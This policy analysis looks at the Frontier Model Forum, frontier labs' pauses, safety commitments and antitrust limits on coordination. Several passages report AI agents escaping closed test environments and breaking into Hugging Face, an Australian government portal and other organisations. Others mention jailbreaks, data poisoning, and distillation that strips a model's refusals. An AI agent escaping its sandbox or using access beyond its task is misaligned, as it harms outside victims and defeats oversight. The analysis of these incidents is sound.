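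These pauses interrupted work that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to do. But a company whose agents break into other organisations' computers has reasons to stop and repair them whatever its rivals do, because it faces lawsuits, regulators and worried customers. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how a lab behaves when caution would mainly benefit other people.

### Amodei's essay and the rival chiefs' answers

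Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable but no better controlled swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. In 2023 he had thought that slowing down made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful systems. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

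Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to using outside evaluators, a step it could take even if its rivals did not. Amodei wrote that the other steps required coordination across the industry and between governments, and that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support.

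The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body, which would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Only Altman's reply matched a specific commitment by a rival, and that commitment covered access for evaluators, not the pace of development.

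Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace and need no coordinated intervention, according to Fladgate. If he is right, the race does not weaken safety and a forum has nothing to restrain. His argument is strongest for accidents that hurt the company that causes them and weaker for harm to people who never bought the product. It is also hard to reconcile with the competitor clauses, in which three labs reserved the right to do less if a rival did less. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' letter.

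In November, Amodei (2026) also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can raise safety standards. In what he called a "Race to the Top", labs copy one another's good practices because safety attracts talented staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Altman's same-day promise about evaluators fits this account fairly well. But Amodei has an obvious interest in the theory, since it justifies building frontier models to influence others who build them, and he acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well, and that the safety standards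 at the "top" are still badly inadequate.

### What the labs did after October

The labs released many new products after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, Sonnet 5.5 six days after that, and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, the day OpenAI began rolling out a new GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* said that week's releases "did not look like a pause". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the debate, counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two more frontier models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

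Releases are a poor measure of whether labs have slowed, though, because a slowdown in training would show up in them only later. A model that reaches customers in October may have finished its main training months earlier.

On 30 November Amodei disclosed one such slowdown. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic "undertook it proactively" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That description seems fair given that the median stay at the top is about seven weeks, although a late start to training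 need not delay the release by as much.

Anthropic also barred each new frontier model from helping to develop more capable ones for its first 14 days, except for safety work. It held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei wanted Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at every frontier lab.

Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could check when training began. Anthropic also decides when its own security is good enough to proceed. The share price rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently did not treat the delay as a heavy loss, although index funds had to buy the shares that day for other reasons. Yet the same blog post contains the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus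 for its share offering, among the risks to investors. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, a risk that few other claims of restraint by a lab carry.

OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day as Amodei. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They also wrote that OpenAI's September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared standards would keep cautious labs from falling behind.

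Any such agreement would need a measure of capability that rivals accept. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, argued in a discussion published by ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI suggested starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own progress on it. If rivals could trust the published figures, they could more easily see who was keeping to a limit.

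The closest the labs have come to joint action since October is a proposed contract between OpenAI and Anthropic. Fladgate reported that the two companies have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models for weaknesses. Each would use the other's ordinary programming interface and guarantee not to keep the other's data. Because the agreement covers models already on sale, it would not delay a release, though a lab that expected its rival to find flaws might test more carefully beforehand.

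### Who acted alone, and who acted together

| Act in 2026 | Alone or with others | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Alone | No known incident |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, summer | Alone | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Employees sign "Pacing the Frontier", July | Across companies; two non-profits helped organise it | The attack, earlier that month |
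| Anthropic pauses some training, August | Alone, within weeks of OpenAI | Its own models' unauthorised actions |
| Labs promise access to outside evaluators, September | Anthropic first, matched by OpenAI the same day | Incidents at both companies, and resignations at Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Alone | An agent's escape from internet restrictions |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Alone | Poor results in internal tests |
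| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Alone | No incident, according to Anthropic |

The two delays without a known incident both come from Anthropic, and in both cases the public has mainly the company's word for the reason. The later one also followed months of public alarm, so outside pressure may have played a part. In the other cases, a failure or a bad test result came first. The labs do race, but they can still slow down. The race has made them slow to do so before something goes wrong, and it has led them to write rules that allow them to keep going.

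None of these pauses depended on a rival pausing too. OpenAI did not ask Anthropic to stop as well, and Google is not known to have matched either company's pauses, although Hassabis had endorsed the call to slow down. The central problem of the release game therefore remains unsolved, because a lab that pauses alone still bears the whole burden.

The Frontier Model Forum has had no visible part in any of this. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the employees' letter. Amodei made his appeal on his personal website, and his rivals answered on X. Hassabis proposed a new body to coordinate a possible slowdown rather than a larger role for the Forum, and OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating their testing agreement directly. The company heads' positions did not follow Forum membership either. Musk backed the call to slow down although his company is outside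 the Forum, while Zuckerberg, whose company is a member, did not.

The Forum may still have helped in ways outsiders can't see, for instance by getting safety staff at different labs used to talking to each other. But OpenAI's November statement suggests that any such help was limited. The company acknowledged that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal. By then it had belonged to the Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for more than three years.

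Part of the explanation may be legal, since an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports that a lawsuit in federal court in California already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of unlawfully agreeing to slow development and so reducing what subscribers get for their money. The plaintiffs rely heavily on the essay and replies of 12 September and on the employees' letter. If public statements of agreement are enough to bring a lawsuit, the Forum's lawyers have good reason to keep release dates off its agenda, even if every member would like to discuss them.

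## What the Frontier Model Forum does, and what it leaves alone

The Forum runs a channel through which members warn each other of dangers, manages a research fund, and publishes guidance on testing and securing frontier models. It leaves many other things to its members, including release dates. None of its work obliges a member to slow down, so the second premise of the charge is true. But most of that work is cooperation on shared interests, and the test of such cooperation is whether members do anything differently because of it.

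### The information-sharing agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. To try the idea out, the Forum had also helped to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had found.

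The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone bypass a model's safeguards or corrupt the model, for example jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack, how it works and what traces it leaves.
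- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems, or acting autonomously.

Suppose a researcher at a Frontier Model Forum member company finds a jailbreak that also works on rivals' models. The agreement is voluntary, so the company decides whether to share the information, and only other members may receive it. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use it, including repairing their own safeguards, writing new safety tests, and generating training examples that close a known gap. None of the nine is to make a product more capable. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

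The limits on use matter most for capabilities of concern. A lab that warns its rivals about a method that makes models much better at hacking also shows them how to improve their own models' hacking. Askell and colleagues had pointed out that sharing research can give away part of a lead, and limiting what recipients may do with the research reduces that loss. The limits are hard to enforce, though, because researchers can't be made to forget what they have read.

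Members also have less reason to send warnings than the channel game suggests. A company gains from every warning it receives, but sending one may expose a flaw in its own product. It may therefore prefer to read the others' reports and contribute few of its own, and a voluntary agreement does not prevent this.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members "have successfully shared" the kinds of information covered, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It does not give the number of warnings, a breakdown by company, or an example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had warned it. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but again gave no example.

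Readers can't tell from the Forum's description of the channel whether members send five warnings a year or five thousand. There are good reasons to keep the details of an unrepaired jailbreak secret, but the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent in a year, how many companies sent at least one, and how quickly the recipients acted, without helping an attacker. The most tangible result it reports is a set of resources for handling dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology and cybersecurity that could serve harmless or harmful ends. The resources include guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. Members apparently built these from shared material, so the channel has been of some use.

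The founders intended information to be shared more widely than it is now. The mandate in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* covers industry, civil society and government, while the 2025 agreement covers six companies. In its February update, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers next, and to build further channels to governments as needed. Starting with a small group that already had lawyers involved was sensible, but companies outside the group, whose models may have the same flaws, depend on a member contacting them separately.

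### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from the Forum's four founding companies and from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Amazon and Meta are not listed as donors. The Forum does not break the total down by donor, so the companies' share is unknown.

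The fund has made two rounds of grants, in April 2024 and December 2025. In the second round, it chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The fund had asked for proposals late in 2024, so applicants waited about a year, in a field where the leading model changes every few weeks.

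An earlier project has had a traceable effect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed with the fund's support to find out whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Anthropic used the test to assess Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. Competing companies tend to underfund shared tests like this, because each can use a test that another has paid for. Anthropic or a philanthropist might still have financed this one without the Forum.

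The grants are tiny beside the members' other spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), or $10 million about every 13 minutes. Data centres cost far more than research grants, so a comparison with the members' own safety research would be fairer, but they publish no comparable figures for it. A small grant can also buy a useful test, as SecureBio's did. But a fund of this size can't offset any pressure that the race puts on safety inside the companies.

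The fund has become less independent since it started. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called the Meridian Institute the fund's "independent administrator". Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. An organisation whose directors all come from AI companies now manages grants to groups that study those companies' models. There is no sign that this has influenced a decision. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles, and it has announced no new contributions.

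### Guidance on safety frameworks and incidents

By the end of July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Four of the reports, all from 2025, cover the parts of a safety framework: assessing dangerous capabilities, classifying risks and setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, and having outside assessors check the results. The fifth, from February 2026, deals with advanced cyber risks. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. That wording is honest about an immature field, but it is hard to say that a member has broken a rule labelled preliminary.

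This guidance can help safety staff compare their methods, and it is free to companies outside the Forum. But it doesn't commit members to keeping any part of their own frameworks. No published Forum requirement prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026.

The Forum's newest product, released in November 2026, is a method for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, and how easy it is to use and to discover, then combine the scores into a tier. The Forum argues that without a common method, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and waste time patching minor ones. A shared scale is a good candidate for cooperation that benefits all members, since a warning is more useful if sender and recipient agree on what "severe" means. The Forum still has to test whether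 different assessors reach similar ratings. Its announcement attaches no duty to any tier, so a member that rates a jailbreak as very dangerous can keep selling the model.

Guidance may become more demanding if standards bodies take it up. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee that the Forum contributes to standards work. His written testimony in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) cites a project at INCITS, an American standards committee, on a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. Customers and regulators could hold companies to a finished standard, though it too would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

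The May 2026 brief on incidents is closer to policy. It distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant to prevent incidents. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum recommends precise definitions of a reportable incident, deadlines that leave time for analysis, and voluntary channels for near-misses. It warns that if sharing information could trigger a duty to report, companies "will rationally limit what they share".

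The warning is reasonable, since engineers who fear hearing from a regulator will put less in writing. Each recommendation also suits the members. Narrow definitions mean fewer reports, and the Forum wants the companies that must report to help write the definitions. If six companies share near-misses only through a confidential channel, neither the government nor anyone else who runs AI agents will learn from them. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum presented it at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, and slides with the same title state that the Forum is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

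### What membership does not require

Neither the entry conditions described earlier nor the Forum's published agreements include:

- a standard that a model must meet before release;
- an outside audit of whether a member follows its own safety framework;
- a duty to warn other members of a danger or to tell them about an incident;
- a penalty for a member that breaks its commitments;
- a limit on how fast a member trains more capable models.

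The information-sharing agreement also seems to be separate from membership. Meserole called it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" and said that all six members were party to it. The Forum has not published the agreement's text, so it may contain duties that outsiders don't know about, such as confidentiality. The Forum has described what members may share under the agreement but has not mentioned anything they must share.

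### The copying of members' models

The best-reported use of the channel concerns a threat to the members' business. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. It cited people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration "rare".

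The copying works by distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google researchers first developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers now commonly use it to produce training data, and labs also distil their own flagship models into smaller, cheaper ones. Labs call distillation adversarial when outsiders do it at large scale and against the terms of service.

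In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* made the safety argument that a student model learns what its teacher can do but not necessarily what it refuses to do. Meserole later told Congress that state-linked attackers could turn the copied capabilities against the United States, and that if the copier releases its model openly, criminals of every kind can use it without safeguards. If a lab has spent months training its model to refuse requests about pathogens, a copy without those refusals undoes much of that work.

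The commercial argument is simpler. A company that can copy a model cheaply can sell it cheaply. Toner's testimony suggests that this concern strongly influences which distillation the industry accepts. She said that people largely regard distillation by outside researchers as legitimate so long as the researchers are not trying to build models that compete commercially with the company's own. Because that test is based on competition rather than safeguards, a rival that copied a model and kept every safeguard would still fail it, while a researcher who removed the safeguards but sold nothing might pass.

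The timing also suggests that the members set the priority. Google and OpenAI published warnings about distillation on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic followed on 23 February, the same day as the Forum's brief. By April the companies were reportedly exchanging data. This is consistent with a real danger that they noticed together, and it also shows how quickly competitors can organise when their revenue is at stake.

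The work therefore serves both safety and commercial defence, and a mixed motive doesn't make it window-dressing. If OpenAI blocks a copying campaign because Anthropic described its pattern, the Forum has changed what a member did. But the case doesn't show whether the Forum can restrain its members, because the burden falls on competitors outside it and no member gives up anything it wants. A longer lead over Chinese labs might give the members room to slow down, or they might continue at full speed and earn more money.

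The method also carries more risk under competition law than sharing a jailbreak report would. Companies that detect copying together have to exchange information about who is using their products and how. If they then agreed which customers to cut off, a court might treat that as a boycott by rivals. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added that guidance on adversarial distillation "would be especially valuable".

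### The incidents of 2026

The channel faced a harder test when members' own AI agents reached outside systems. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, four of the Forum's six members, confirmed that agents had broken out of closed test environments, Fladgate reported. In some cases the agents had accessed live systems. Three of the cases have fairly clear dates. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), those for the Anthropic case from the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and those for the Australian case from Fladgate.

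| Member | What happened | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models got into the systems of three organisations during wrongly configured tests | From April 2026 | 30 July, through Anthropic |
| OpenAI | An agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for Australian health statistics | June 2026 | 23 September, through Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July, through Hugging Face; OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July |

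A few days after the Australian announcement, OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies. Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable.

The information-sharing agreement appears to cover events like these, since its capabilities of concern include cyberattacks and model autonomy. A warning could also have been useful, because Anthropic's first breach came about three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A short message about checking that test environments were really closed would have been easy to send. But Anthropic could not have sent it in the spring if its staff discovered the April breach only when they went back through old records in July.

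No known public record shows that the Forum passed on a warning about any of these incidents. Its three announcements on information sharing all predate the first disclosure, and its November 2026 release concerns people who jailbreak models, not agents that escape from tests. Because the exchange is confidential, the public record would look much the same whether a warning had worked or nobody had sent one. A dated statement from a member that it had sent or received a warning would settle the question without revealing how the agents got out.

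The Forum did publish relevant advice in time, in a brief on the security of AI agents that appeared on 3 June, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Drawing on the brief in his testimony the next day, Meserole said that models fail in ways that are hard to predict, so developers should put fixed controls on the environment an agent runs in, to contain the damage when something goes wrong. He also advised limiting what an agent can do to what its task needs. OpenAI's test environment did not contain its agents in July. Perhaps the people running the evaluation never saw the brief, or they followed it and it wasn't enough.

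The incidents also show a limit that members could not remove by being more diligent. The channel is open only to the six companies, so the victims, Hugging Face and the Australian government, could not receive anything through it. In both cases, the public first heard about the breach from the victim's side.

### Tests of each other's models

Some of the members' closest cooperation has taken place outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and in August they published the results. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to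 help with simulated misuse.

Each company let a rival look for faults in its models and publish them, which is more than the Forum asks of its members. This was not restraint, because neither company had to delay anything. A lab is well qualified to examine another's models because it knows where its own fail, but it is also a competitor with an interest in the result. Publishing both sets of findings together reduced that problem, since a company that exaggerated its rival's faults could expect the same in return.

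The legally binding agreement that the two companies were reportedly negotiating in autumn 2026 would go further than a one-off exercise, because it would give each company a legal claim if the other withdrew access or kept its data. But it would cover commercially available models, and the escapes of 2026 happened in the companies' internal test environments. An outsider testing a finished model would not have seen that those environments were open to the internet. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September are better placed to notice such a fault.

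### What competition law allows

Defenders of the Forum can reply that antitrust law keeps its agenda thin. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Under US antitrust law, a concern for safety does not always justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. Labs that agreed to hold back better models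 because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

Sharing threat warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies meant technical data such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which included an antitrust exemption for exchanges of cyber threat indicators. These texts fit a report of a jailbreak or a break-in quite well, but they fit less well when a company warns that its model can help design a pathogen, which is a danger to the public but not an attack on a computer system.

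Joint standards have partial protection from antitrust law. A 2004 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a standards body's work instead of condemning it automatically, and it limits the damages the body must pay if it notified the authorities in advance. The law does not shield the companies that take part. Companies can also ask the Justice Department, through a business review, whether it would sue over a planned collaboration.

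But companies have lacked general guidance since December 2024, when the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* by the newsletter writer aicentral. The guidelines had described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, so a cautious lawyer had some reason to say no to anything unusual.

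Dario Amodei raised the problem in his September essay, writing that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded within days at Georgetown University. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that established companies wanted to keep newcomers out. He added that everyone "should be deeply suspicious", in remarks reported by The Indian Express (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse.

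OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without one. He and Amodei may have meant different things, which would explain the apparent contradiction between them. The talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. By October the request had grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

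Many specialists agree with Lehane about ordinary safety work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that frontier labs have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, promised that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Kanter also said that AI firms do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. That is hard to reconcile with the competitor clauses in three members' safety frameworks.

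The companies' worry about coordinating on pace is well founded. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the speed of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases. An official's reassurance is also of limited use, because private parties can sue whatever the agencies think, as the four consumers did in California in September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint includes Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Only an act of Congress could reliably protect the companies from such claims.

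Competition law can therefore explain why the Forum sets no limits on pace and no common release dates, but it explains few of the other things that membership doesn't require. The Sherman Act doesn't stop the Forum from publishing how many warnings its members send. Outside audits of members' own safety frameworks would not require them to exchange commercial secrets, and an industry body may normally expel a member that breaks reasonable safety rules, as long as it doesn't use those rules to shut out competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust waiver.

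A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would remove some of the remaining doubt. It would give AI companies a narrow exemption to share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September a person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. The exemption would cover warnings about pathogens, escaped agents and probably distillation, which the existing rules for cyber threats cover marginally, if at all. As described, it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

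## Whether forum members keep their promises better than other companies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have made some of the same promises to governments as companies outside it, so the two groups' records of keeping them can be compared. The charge of window-dressing would be much stronger if members did no better than the others. A better record would weaken the charge somewhat, but the Forum might not be the reason for it.

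*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main comparison. It scored 16 companies on the White House commitments. Seven of them signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The six Forum members had the six highest scores.

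### The eight commitments and how the study scored them

The companies promised to:

1. look for dangers in their models by attacking them, both in-house and with outside experts (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
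6. publish reports on their models' capabilities, limits and safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. use AI against society's greatest challenges and help people learn about it.

The White House set out the commitments in three pages, without saying how much testing would be enough or creating a way to check what the companies did. Wang and colleagues therefore turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the commitments word for word. A company earned one point for each indicator it met, so public reporting, with seven indicators, carried more than three times the weight of rewards for outsiders, which had two.

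The scorers accepted only evidence that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them, working separately, scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

A zero therefore means that a company had not published adequate proof, though it may still have acted. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing proof and scored badly, especially on security, where published details can help a thief.

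### Where members lead

The average score was 53 per cent, and scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Forum members averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41. Among the members, OpenAI was followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent, Google at 77, Microsoft at 73, and Amazon and Meta at 67 each. IBM had the highest score of the other companies, at 53.

Adding up the scores that Wang and colleagues published for each indicator shows how the lead varies by commitment:

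| Commitment | Indicators | Six Forum members | Ten other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 83% | 35% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 44% | 10% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 75% | 10% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 75% | 43% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 50% | 27% |

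The security of model weights was the weakest area. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The higher figure includes the full three points that Palantir received by default because it does not build frontier models. No company outside the Forum had shown that it met any part of this commitment. The Forum's members had shown that they met less than half of it, and Meta had not shown that it met any.

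Hardly any company could show that it had kept the more demanding promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. They were also the only ones to show that they gave a government non-public information about their models, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

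### Points for belonging to the Forum

Forum members earned some of their points in the study just for being members. Each got one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a body that shares sensitive information about risks, and the evidence for both was its Forum membership. Another point, for having joined any forum at all, gave members no advantage because all 16 companies earned it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

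The evidence for the two membership points is thin. For most members, the scorers cited the Forum's own website and noted that the Forum shares information as the commitment describes. But the members did not announce their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off, so in effect they received credit for a channel they were still negotiating and trying out.

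These points explain little of the lead, however. Leaving out all four indicators on information sharing gives the members an average of 73 per cent and the others 42, which narrows the lead only from 34 percentage points to 32. A harsher correction deducts the two membership points only from the members' scores. The members then average 68 per cent, and the lowest-scoring of them, Amazon and Meta, still beat IBM by 60 per cent to 53.

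Other features of the scoring helped companies outside the Forum. Seven of these companies received all four points for marking AI-generated content because their main models produced no audio or images, as did Anthropic, a Forum member. Without those indicators and the four on information sharing, members lead by 68 per cent to 33. Giving each of the eight commitments equal weight produces a similar result, 72 per cent to 35. The members' higher scores therefore don't depend on these scoring choices.

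### Companies that were already different

A selection effect could produce the same lead even if the Forum had no influence. All six members signed the White House commitments in the first round, in July 2023. Wang and colleagues found that companies in that round averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the September group, and they suspected that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study can't separate the effect of membership from whatever led companies to sign early, because Inflection was the only early signatory outside the Forum. Inflection scored 37 per cent, but it makes a poor test case, since most of its staff had moved to Microsoft in the spring of 2024.

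The members also sell the most capable models, which is a better explanation for their higher scores than their size. Such companies have weights worth stealing, and customers and politicians ask them about safety tests, so much of what the study counted would make sense for them with or without a forum. Most members are also very large, and a large company can more easily pay for a red team and for people to write about its work. But Apple and Nvidia are as large as the biggest members and scored 13 and 50 per cent, while Anthropic, a far smaller company, scored 80.

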